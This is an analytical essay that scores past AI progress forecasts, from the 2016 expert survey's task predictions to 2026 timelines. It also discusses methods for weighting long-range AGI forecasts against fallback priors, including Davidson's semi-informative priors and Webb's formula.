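| Make video of a scene from a new angle | 2028 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Outrun the fastest humans over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | 30% | No | Probably |
| Play any computer game like a novice after 10 minutes | 2028 | 25% | No | Unclear |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2031 | 20% | No | Probably |
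| Translate an unknown language from one parallel text | 2033 | 20% | No | Unclear |
| Beat the best Go players with only as much practice | 2034 | 10% | No | Unclear |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | 1% | No | Unclear |
| Match the best students in the Putnam maths contest | 2050 | 5% | No | Yes |
| Routinely find and prove publishable theorems | 2059 | 5% | No | Probably |

Several verdicts depend on how strictly we read the wording. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games in 2020. *Atari early*, a blog post from the survey's organisers, treats this as an early success, but Levermore marked the task as not done. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.2% of *StarCraft 2* players in 2019, but it didn't play from screen video or show that it could beat the very best players half the time. In April 2026 a humanoid robot reportedly ran a half-marathon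 in Beijing faster than the human world record, which would imply it could also win a 5 km race.

The mathematics results are clearer. In late 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The verdict on publishable theorems is only "probably" because the survey also required AI to choose the theorems itself, and to choose and prove them routinely.

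The definition of "feasible" also makes it hard to show that a forecast was wrong. At some point since 2016, a leading lab could perhaps have mastered *Angry Birds* within a year, but nobody has had much reason to try. The long delay on laundry and LEGO is better evidence that those tasks were harder than researchers expected.

### How good were the ten-year forecasts?

Early verdicts on the survey were favourable. Levermore judged that ten tasks were feasible by February 2023 and that the researchers had expected about nine. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that the researchers' view of the overall pace of progress was "just right". Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to be feasible 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

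But someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be done, and so gave each task a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Levermore's method probably understates the researchers' accuracy a little, because it rounds many of their probabilities down. Even so, the score isn't evidence that they knew which tasks would come first.

We can check this more directly by ranking the tasks by their 50% dates. If we leave out the image-sorting task, which has two dates, the ranking gives an AUC of 0.67 on Levermore's verdicts. Much of the margin over 0.5 comes from the six tasks with dates after 2030, none of which was done by 2023. Without those six, the AUC is 0.54, too close to 0.5 to rule out guessing. The researchers could tell that writing a bestselling novel was further off than answering factual questions, but they were barely better than chance at ranking the tasks they expected within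 about twelve years.

The ten-year probabilities can now be scored too. They imply that the researchers expected about 13 tasks to be done. If we count only a "yes" in the last column as done, the total is 14, the Brier score is 0.25 and the AUC is 0.64. If we also count "probably", the total is 21, the Brier score is 0.32 and the AUC is 0.55. The researchers were right about the overall pace on the strict count and underestimated it on the generous count. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, and their forecasts did not beat that on either count.

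The researchers mainly misjudged which kinds of task would be hard. Levermore noticed in 2023 that AI was progressing faster than expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics. For the seven tasks in the table that involve transcription, translation, coding, essays or answering questions, researchers gave an average chance of 47% within ten years, and AI can now do all seven. They gave the same average chance to the three tasks that need a robot body, and AI has probably managed one of them.

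These numbers are small, and the tasks aren't independent. Language models account for most of the successes, much as they did for the AI results in the persuasion tournament. A researcher who had foreseen that one development would have scored far better on about a dozen tasks.

A list of only the tasks AI has mastered would make the researchers' forecasts look far too slow, because it would leave out the tasks that are overdue. The Putnam result came about 25 years before its 50% date, but any task with a 2050 date that is on such a list in 2026 must have come early. By the start of 2023, the 50% dates for *Angry Birds*, laundry, *StarCraft 2* and the 20-minute Atari task had all passed without AI mastering them.

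The same problem affects newer forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis). The question resolved "yes" about a year later, which counts in favour of anyone who gave a higher probability. But questions about what will happen by 2040 can't resolve "no" before then, so for now we can score only the forecasts where AI progressed quickly.

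### The moving date for human-level AI

The researchers' forecast of human-level AI can't be scored yet, but we can see how it changed. The 2016 survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Later surveys used the same definition or a similar one. The 2012–13 survey used a definition that is easier to meet, so the earlier date it forecast isn't directly comparable.

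| Survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2022 | 2040 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2019 | – | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |

The expected date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey. The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022), which also found that researchers first contacted in 2019 held similar views to those surveyed in 2016. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, when the expected wait was 24 years, down from 37 a year earlier.

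A large revision can be reasonable if forecasters have learned something important. But for the 32 specific tasks, the researchers' 50% dates moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, and 11 of them moved later. It is hard to see what researchers could have learned that would justify moving the date for automating every task thirteen years earlier while barely changing the dates for most individual tasks.

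The wording of the question affected forecasts even more than the year of the survey did. In 2023, people asked to name the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while answers from people asked for probabilities by fixed years implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues got an answer of 2047 when they asked when machines could do all tasks, and 2116 when they asked about all occupations. In 2016, the median estimate of the chance of human-level AI within twenty years was 10% when the question was about tasks and 0.01% when it was about occupations.

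Forecasts also differed widely by where researchers had studied. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Both groups had access to the same published research, so at least one group's forecast must have depended heavily on something else.

### Open Philanthropy's 10%

In May 2016, the same month the survey began, Open Philanthropy made a forecast to guide its own grants. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave the chance of such AI within twenty years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Coefficient Giving's *What Open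 Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* restates the forecast as at least 10% by 2036.

More than half of the twenty years have passed, but the forecast will be hard to score even in 2036 because "at least 10%" is only a lower limit. It is consistent with a probability of 10%, 40% or 90%, and if transformative AI arrives by then, those probabilities would give Brier scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.01.

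Suppose we treat the forecast as exactly 10% and compare it with a skeptic's 1%. As with the tournament's question about Bostrom, only a "yes" would give us much evidence about which forecast was better. A "yes" is ten times as likely under Open Philanthropy's forecast as under the skeptic's, while a "no", which both thought more likely, is only 1.1 times as likely under the skeptic's forecast as under Open Philanthropy's.

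People may not agree, even in 2036, on whether the answer is "yes". Open Philanthropy explained in a footnote that the impact need not have happened by then, as long as developments in AI have "more-or-less" locked it in. That could be hard to settle, just as historians could argue for decades about when the industrial revolution became inevitable.

Many people now think that advanced AI will arrive well before 2036. Opinion has therefore moved towards Open Philanthropy's forecast, but this doesn't show that the forecast was accurate, because the newer forecasts may be wrong too.

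### Timelines in late 2026

The shortest prominent timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

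In the 2016 survey, researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years estimated a 0% chance that machines could take over the job of AI researcher within ten years and a 1% chance within twenty. Lifland and colleagues forecast that machines will be able to do so about eleven years after the survey.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence came from METR, a research group that measures AI abilities. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

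They then tried several ways of projecting the trend. Extending the recent pace in a straight line predicted a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, while extending staff members' estimates of how much AI helps them predicted one by mid-2028. But the methods share much of the same evidence, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If the true rate is at the bottom of that range and AI accounts for the same share of the acceleration, AI is speeding up progress only about 1.2-fold.

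The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a long way, both earlier and later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* lists one member's median date for AGI as 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in November 2025. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the expected automation of coding more than a year earlier. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only a slight further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but a large change followed less than three months later.

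These revisions were appropriate responses to new evidence, but they also show that the earlier dates were not very reliable. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress in 2025 was only about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on one coding test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The group says it then underestimated the pace of progress in 2026.

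Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In late February 2026, the combined estimate of about 1,800 people on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 2033. For a separate Metaculus question about a weaker form of general AI, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported an estimate of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date estimated in early 2020.

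The expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expects AGI later still. Its median forecasts in April and May 2026 were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Together these imply about a 20% chance by 2039. The superforecasters on the panel gave a median year of 2047, slightly earlier than the experts, whereas in the persuasion tournament superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts.

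The panel was forecasting whether most of its own members would agree that AGI exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises asking panellists what other panellists will say, because the answers mix their views of AI with their views of their colleagues. A commenter replied that researchers often use such questions to encourage honest answers. The panel's forecasts also predate METR's estimate, so the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project may partly reflect the six months between them.

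### What changes when the horizon is short

Lifland and colleagues published their update less than fourteen months before the start of 2028. That is close to the range the Good Judgment Project tested, in which superforecasters still did much better than chance a year ahead. The objection that nobody can forecast decades ahead no longer applies to this part of their forecast.

The forecast will also be much easier to learn from than Open Philanthropy's. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 and a skeptic gives 5%. If it arrives, the first person will have given that outcome ten times the probability the skeptic did, and if it doesn't, the skeptic will have given that outcome 1.9 times the probability the first person did. Either result would be evidence about who is the better forecaster, though it wouldn't settle the question, and it would come in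 about a year.

But the question still differs from those in the tournaments. AI has never taken over AI research, so forecasters have no base rate like those for elections and prisoner releases. Outsiders may also be unable to tell when it has happened, since the definition depends on whether a company would rather lose its human staff or its AI.

Good forecasts of AI progress over one year don't remove this difficulty. Epoch AI describes a survey in which half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Their median forecasts of AI's scores on research-related tests at the end of 2025 were mostly accurate. But forecasting human-level AI also requires judging which test scores would amount to it, and someone who expected human-level AI later could have made the same forecasts for 2025.

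Some forecasts also still have long horizons. The expert panel's figures imply about an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2039. Even the AI Futures Project's range leaves a 35% to 65% chance that AI won't surpass top experts before 2028, and if it doesn't, the group will have to decide again how far ahead to forecast.

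## How much weight should a decades-long AI forecast get?

If someone's yes-or-no forecasts are worthless, we can ignore them and say 50%, or use the base rate. A forecast of when AGI will arrive has no such obvious replacement. We can't say 50% for every date, because a 50% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2056 would mean it has no chance of arriving in between. We could give every year an equal chance, but only after choosing a last year. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 50% if the range runs from 2027 to 2046, but 10% if it runs from 2027 to 2126.

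Anyone who sets aside a long-range AI forecast has to use some other probability distribution over dates. For example, someone who dismisses "60% by 2046" as guesswork and then plans as if AGI won't exist by then is assuming a probability near zero, which is also a confident long-range forecast.

### What to fall back on

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) developed a fallback forecast for AGI, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, the usual date for the start of AI research, and who learns each year only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson then asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

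The simplest answer uses Laplace's rule of succession, under which the next attempt after $n$ failures in a row has a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success. If each year counts as one attempt to build AGI, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI was 1 in 66 in 2021 and about 20% by 2036.

Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice, since it rises to 99% if each month counts as an attempt instead of each year.

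Davidson's solution is to start with a lower chance of success in the first year, $1/N$, and reduce it as the failures accumulate. With Davidson's preferred setting for how quickly to reduce it, the chance of success within the next $m$ years after $n$ failures is

$$P = \frac{m}{N+n+m-1}.$$

Laplace's rule is the case where $N$ is 2. Davidson's central choice is 300, which gives a 16/379, or about 4%, chance of AGI by 2036. The 64 years of failure reduce the chance of AGI in a single year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Someone who thinks AGI by 2036 is much less likely than 4% can't base that view mainly on the failures so far. They would have to think that even in 1956 it was reasonable to expect AGI to take many centuries, or have other evidence that it is far away.

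The first column of probabilities below uses Davidson's dates. The second applies the same formula at the end of 2026, after 70 failures, assuming AGI hasn't arrived.

| Chance of success in the first year | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2046, seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 22% |
| 1 in 50 | 12% | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 11% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.8% |
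| 1 in 3,000 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Davidson also tried counting attempts by effort instead of by years. In one version, an attempt is each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and in another, it is each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson expected both quantities to grow quickly, which would mean more attempts before 2036, and the central estimates for 2036 rose to 8% and 15%, respectively. A weighted average of all three versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices that Davidson found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18% by 2036.

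The result depends mostly on the first-year chance, which Davidson estimated by comparing AGI with other achievements. Davidson thought the most relevant comparison was with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. Davidson lists 11 examples of scientific and technological success, which took a median of 75 years. The other comparisons were with technologies that transformed work and society, technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020, and famous mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any year.

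The main objection is that a list of successes leaves out fields that failed, such as alchemy. Davidson acknowledges this bias and tries to correct for it by assuming a 25% chance of success within 100 years, although the list alone might suggest something closer to 50% within 50 years. But the size of the correction is a guess. Reviewers suggested comparing AGI with ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, cheaply turning lead into gold, and flying to the moon. Of these, only flying to the moon has happened, so this comparison would probably give a much lower first-year chance.

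A commenter on Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, published by Open Philanthropy, pointed out that the report's reasoning should also apply to similar technologies, such as mind reading or highly accurate forecasting more than ten years ahead. If it gave each of many such technologies a good chance of arriving soon, we would have to expect several within a few years. Davidson used this problem to set an upper limit on the chance that each technology arrives in the first year. If fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and we expect fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years, that chance should be below about 1 in 100.

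Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of Davidson's report, agrees that the choice of comparisons makes a large difference. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the explanation called the method useless, arguing that there is no clear "first trial" at building AGI and no reason why the probability of success on that trial should determine the chance of later success.

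The fallback also ignores what AI can already do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term probabilities too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. AI has improved a great deal since then, so this could now make the probabilities too low. Using the fallback makes sense only for someone who thinks nobody can judge how close AI has come to AGI.

### Mixing a forecast with a fallback

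Most people will want to give a long-range forecast some weight without trusting it completely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2046 and our fallback estimate is 20%. That fallback is close to what Laplace's rule gives and well above Davidson's estimate, which Epoch AI puts at about 11% by 2050.

One way to combine the two is to average their log-odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 60% is odds of 1.5 and 20% is odds of 0.25. If $w$ is the weight on the forecaster,

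$$\text{combined odds} = 1.5^{\,w} \times 0.25^{\,1-w}.$$

With equal weights, the combined odds are the square root of 1.5 × 0.25, or about 0.61, which is a probability of 38%. The table shows other weights and lower fallbacks.

| Weight on the forecaster's 60% | Fallback of 20% | Fallback of 10% | Fallback of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 49% | 44% | 39% |
| 50% | 38% | 29% | 22% |
| 25% | 28% | 18% | 11% |
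| 0% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The less we trust the forecaster, the more the choice of fallback matters, so skeptics have the most reason to examine theirs. Changing the fallback from 20% to 5% lowers the result by about a fifth if the forecast gets 75% of the weight, and by more than half if it gets 25%.

A simple average of the probabilities would give almost the same answers as log-odds averaging for the 20% fallback (50%, 40% and 30%). The methods differ more when one probability is extreme. If the fallback were 0.1% and the weights were equal, simple averaging would give about 30% and log-odds averaging about 4%. Log-odds averaging gives extreme probabilities more influence, so it suits a fallback based on good evidence better than one based on ignorance.

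The weight given to a decades-long AI forecast should come from a decay curve showing how much skill AI forecasters retain, relative to the fallback, at horizons such as twenty years. No such curve exists for AI, and curves that fit the same first year of data can imply anything from no skill to substantial skill at ten years.

Even a good decay curve would be awkward to apply to a timeline, because it can make the combined probability fall as the date gets later. Suppose we give the forecaster a weight of 75% at twenty years and 50% at thirty, and give the rest to the fallback. The forecaster's probabilities are 60% by 2046 and 62% by 2056, and the fallback's are 20% and 25%. Averaging the log odds with these weights gives 49% by 2046 but only 42% by 2056, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2046 has also happened by 2056.

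We can avoid this by mixing the chances for each period separately. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2046, the forecaster's numbers imply a 5% chance that it arrives in the following ten years, and the fallback's imply about 6%. Applying a mix of those two to the remaining 51% raises the total from 49% by 2046 to about 52% by 2056. This method also lets us trust the forecaster more about the next two years than about the 2040s, even though the forecast of "60% by 2046" covers both.

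### A formula for the weight

The economist Duncan Webb proposed a model that turns the growth of forecasting error into a weight. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* explains it and tries to fill in the numbers. Webb was interested in how much good a charitable programme will do in each future year. Before studying a programme, we have a rough idea of its likely effect, and $V$ is the variance of that prior belief. A study then gives us a forecast of the effect $t$ years ahead. The forecast is right on average, but it contains random error, or noise, with variance $\sigma^2(t)$. If both follow normal distributions, the weight on the forecast should be

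$$w(t) = \frac{V}{V+\sigma^2(t)},$$

and the rest of the weight stays on the prior belief. When the noise equals $V$, we should move halfway from what we believed before to what the forecast says. When the noise is nine times $V$, we should move only a tenth of the way.

For an AI forecast, we can treat the fallback's log-odds as the prior belief and the forecaster's log-odds as the noisy forecast. Webb's formula then gives the weight $w$ in the log-odds average. To use it, we would still need to know how uncertain the fallback is and how noisy the forecaster is at each horizon.

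David Rhys Bernard used eight randomised trials in development economics to estimate how noise grows. The trials compared people who received help, such as cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan or deworming in Kenya, with similar people who didn't. The forecasts came from a statistical model rather than from people. The model was first fitted to data from a separate group of people to find how early outcomes, such as school attendance, relate to later ones, such as income. It was then applied to a trial's early results to predict the later difference between the trial's two groups.

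The forecasts underestimated the benefits by an average of 0.047 standard deviations, so Bernard corrected all of them by that amount. He then compared forecasts of the same outcome made at different times, such as forecasts of ten-year income based on two years of results and on six. Comparing forecasts of the same outcome prevents easy long-range questions from hiding a decline in accuracy, a problem that affects most tournament data.

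Rethink Priorities reports that the noise grew by 0.0009 a year in these comparisons and by 0.0026 a year without the control for question difficulty. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. For $V$, Bernard used the variance of the programmes' actual long-run effects, 0.054. At twenty years the weight is therefore

$$\frac{0.054}{0.054 + 20 \times 0.0009} = 75\%$$

with the first estimate and about 51% with the second. At the upper ends of the two 95% confidence intervals, the weights fall to 47% and 32%.

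Bernard also extended the straight line far beyond the data. With the preferred estimate, the weight falls to 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168. He calls the assumption that the line stays straight "heroic". The weight could fall to 10% after only 68 years if the noise grows at an increasing rate, or after 13,276 years if it grows at a decreasing rate. The data are thin even near twenty years, because only the Kenyan deworming trial followed people for more than twelve.

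A more basic objection is that Bernard kept $V$ constant, when our prior uncertainty usually grows with the horizon too. If $V$ and the noise grow in proportion, the weight never falls. Suppose that without any forecast we could guess next year's price of computing power to within about 20%, but the price in 2046 only to within a factor of 100. A forecast that is typically wrong by a factor of ten would be useless for next year, but for 2046 it should get a weight of about 80%, because it is much more accurate than our guess without it.

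### Do these trials tell us anything about AI?

There is little reason to use Bernard's twenty-year weights of 75% and 51% to forecast AGI, although they happen to match two of the weights in the AI example and would give about 49% and 38% for AGI by 2046. The statistical method was trained on data about people whose later lives were already known. There are no other societies in which AGI has already arrived, so no model can be trained to recognize the early signs that precede it.

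Bernard could also remove the forecasts' average error because the trials had finished. With AI forecasts, we don't know whether the typical forecaster expects AGI too early or too late. Webb's formula assumes no such bias, and asking more forecasters would not reduce an error they all share.

The trials also measured average effects across many people, so one participant's illness or good luck made little difference. The arrival of AGI is a single event, which a war or a new law could delay by years. Bernard warns that the relationship between noise and horizon might differ in other fields. The trials show that noise can grow slowly over a decade or so in one field, and researchers could use the same method on AI questions that resolve within a few years.

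Disagreement between capable forecasters gives a rough idea of the noise in AI forecasts. In the comparison of the persuasion tournament with Samotsvety, two groups with good short-range records gave 63% and 20.5% for similar questions about AGI by 2050. Their odds differ by a factor of about 6.6, slightly more than the factor of 6 between the forecaster and the fallback in the example. If capable forecasters differ from each other as much as one of them differs from a formula that ignores all recent progress, it is hard to justify a weight near 100% on any one of them. Their disagreement may also understate the noise, because mistakes that both groups share don't show up in it.

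The weight depends on two quantities in Webb's formula, but nobody has measured either of them for AI, so for now it has to be a judgment.

### Can we find out sooner?

Forecasters might learn about a distant outcome from much earlier events. Tetlock and his co-author Scoblic suggest writing clusters of short-range questions whose answers would show which of several imagined futures is becoming more likely, according to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020). During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, forecasters could estimate the chance of having an effective vaccine by the following spring. If they thought it unlikely, governments would be wise to plan for a long pandemic.

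Suppose we give AGI by 2046 a 38% chance, and choose an indicator that will resolve in 2030, such as whether AI can run a small company for a year without help. We think a "yes" has a 60% chance if AGI is coming by 2046 and a 20% chance if it isn't. A "yes" in 2030 should then raise our forecast to 65%, and a "no" should lower it to 23%.

The weakness is that the 60% and 20% are also judgments about the long run. Forecasters can check by 2030 whether the indicator happened, but not whether it meant what they thought. Axios adds that people are bad at recognising, at the time, which events will shape the future. In the persuasion tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on the short-range indicators, so most of the results would have given neither side a reason to change its mind.

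More indicators help only if they provide separate evidence. If three indicators like the one above all came out "yes" and we treated them as independent, our forecast would rise from 38% to 94%. If all three depended on the same advance in language models, the forecast should be closer to 65%.

Conditional forecasts make these judgments explicit. In 2026, a forecaster would say how likely AGI is by 2046 if the indicator comes out "yes", and how likely it is if the indicator comes out "no". We can immediately check whether these answers are consistent with the forecaster's overall probability. In the example, the indicator has about a 35% chance of a "yes", and the probability of AGI is 65% after a "yes" and 23% after a "no". The weighted average is about 38%, which matches the overall forecast. Someone who gave 50% in both cases but 38% overall would be contradicting themselves.

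In 2030 we could also check whether forecasters moved to the probability they had said they would adopt. If they didn't, they either learned something else in the meantime or were unwilling to change their minds. This would be a useful test of how people handle evidence, but someone could pass it even if their view of AI was consistent but completely wrong.

The persuasion tournament paid people to predict other forecasters' answers. Such payments reward people for predicting the group's shared mistakes as well as its correct answers, so we can't use them to judge how much weight the group deserves.

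A variation would be to pay people for predicting what a respected panel will say in several years, when there is more evidence. Forecasters who expect the panel to raise its probability would have a reason to say so now. Their predictions could show that the panel is slow to accept what others already know, but the panel's later opinion would still be a forecast.

Researchers can also study how forecasts are revised. Someone who gives AGI by 2046 a 38% chance and expects to say 50% by 2030 should say 50% already, because a good forecast takes into account what the forecaster expects to learn. If a group's probabilities keep moving in the same direction for many years, its earlier forecasts probably missed something predictable. A single large revision is much weaker evidence of this, because it may be a response to a real surprise.

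### When plans can change

Another way around the problem is to rely less on long-range forecasts. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, argue that when people can revise their plans, uncertainty about the distant future doesn't necessarily make accurate forecasts of it very valuable, although people often assume it does.

In their model, a planner chooses a level of some activity in every period, such as how much a firm produces. The best level changes over time. The planner loses more the further the chosen level is from the best one, and also pays for each change:

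$$\text{loss} = (\text{distance from the best level})^2 + \alpha \times (\text{size of the change})^2.$$

The cost of a change is proportional to the square of its size, so moving ten units at once costs 100$\alpha$, while moving one unit in each of ten periods costs 10$\alpha$ in total. This favours long-range forecasts, because a planner with early warning can adjust gradually.

In each period of Millner and Heyen's model, a planner gets new forecasts for all future periods. Millner and Heyen ask how the planner would divide a fixed amount of forecasting precision between near and distant periods. If they ignore the better forecasts that will arrive later, distant periods often look more important because they are more uncertain. Once they take later forecasts into account, most of the precision goes to forecasts one to four periods ahead. Very little goes to forecasts more than ten periods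 ahead, even when changing decisions is very costly, because accurate short-range forecasts can help the planner correct earlier mistakes before they do much damage.

In the model, a period is the time between one set of forecasts and the next, and the planner can act in each one. The most valuable AI forecasts would then look one to four years ahead for a company that reviews its plans every year, and ten to forty years ahead for an institution that can change course only once a decade. Reviewing plans more often is therefore one way to depend less on long-range AI forecasts.

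The argument also requires good short-range forecasts. The persuasion tournament's superforecasters gave an average probability of less than 10% to four AI results that happened within three years, so a planner who had relied on them for early warning would have been surprised.

The result doesn't hold when people can't revise a decision. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who need a forecast for the whole season when they plant because they can't change crops a couple of months later if the weather is bad. Similarly, a company that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't take them back when it learns more about the risks.

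Long lead times cause the same problem. If a country needs ten years to build power stations or train enough specialists, a reliable forecast one year ahead comes nine years too late. Millner and Heyen also assume that doing too much is as bad as doing too little, and that the planner is too small to affect what happens. Their model suits a town adapting to climate change better than it suits the world deciding how much to limit it. For AI, it suits a firm deciding how many people to hire better than it suits governments deciding whether to restrict the technology.

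A rough probability may still be enough for decisions that can't wait. Suppose a government must decide now whether to start a twenty-year programme that will be worth ten times its cost if AGI exists by 2046, and nothing otherwise. The programme's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of AGI by then is above 10%. Every mixture in the earlier table that gives the forecaster a weight above zero passes that test, even with a fallback of 5%. If the programme would be worth only three times its cost, the chance has to be above 33%. With a fallback of 20%, the government should then start the programme if it gives the forecaster a weight of 50%, but not 25%.
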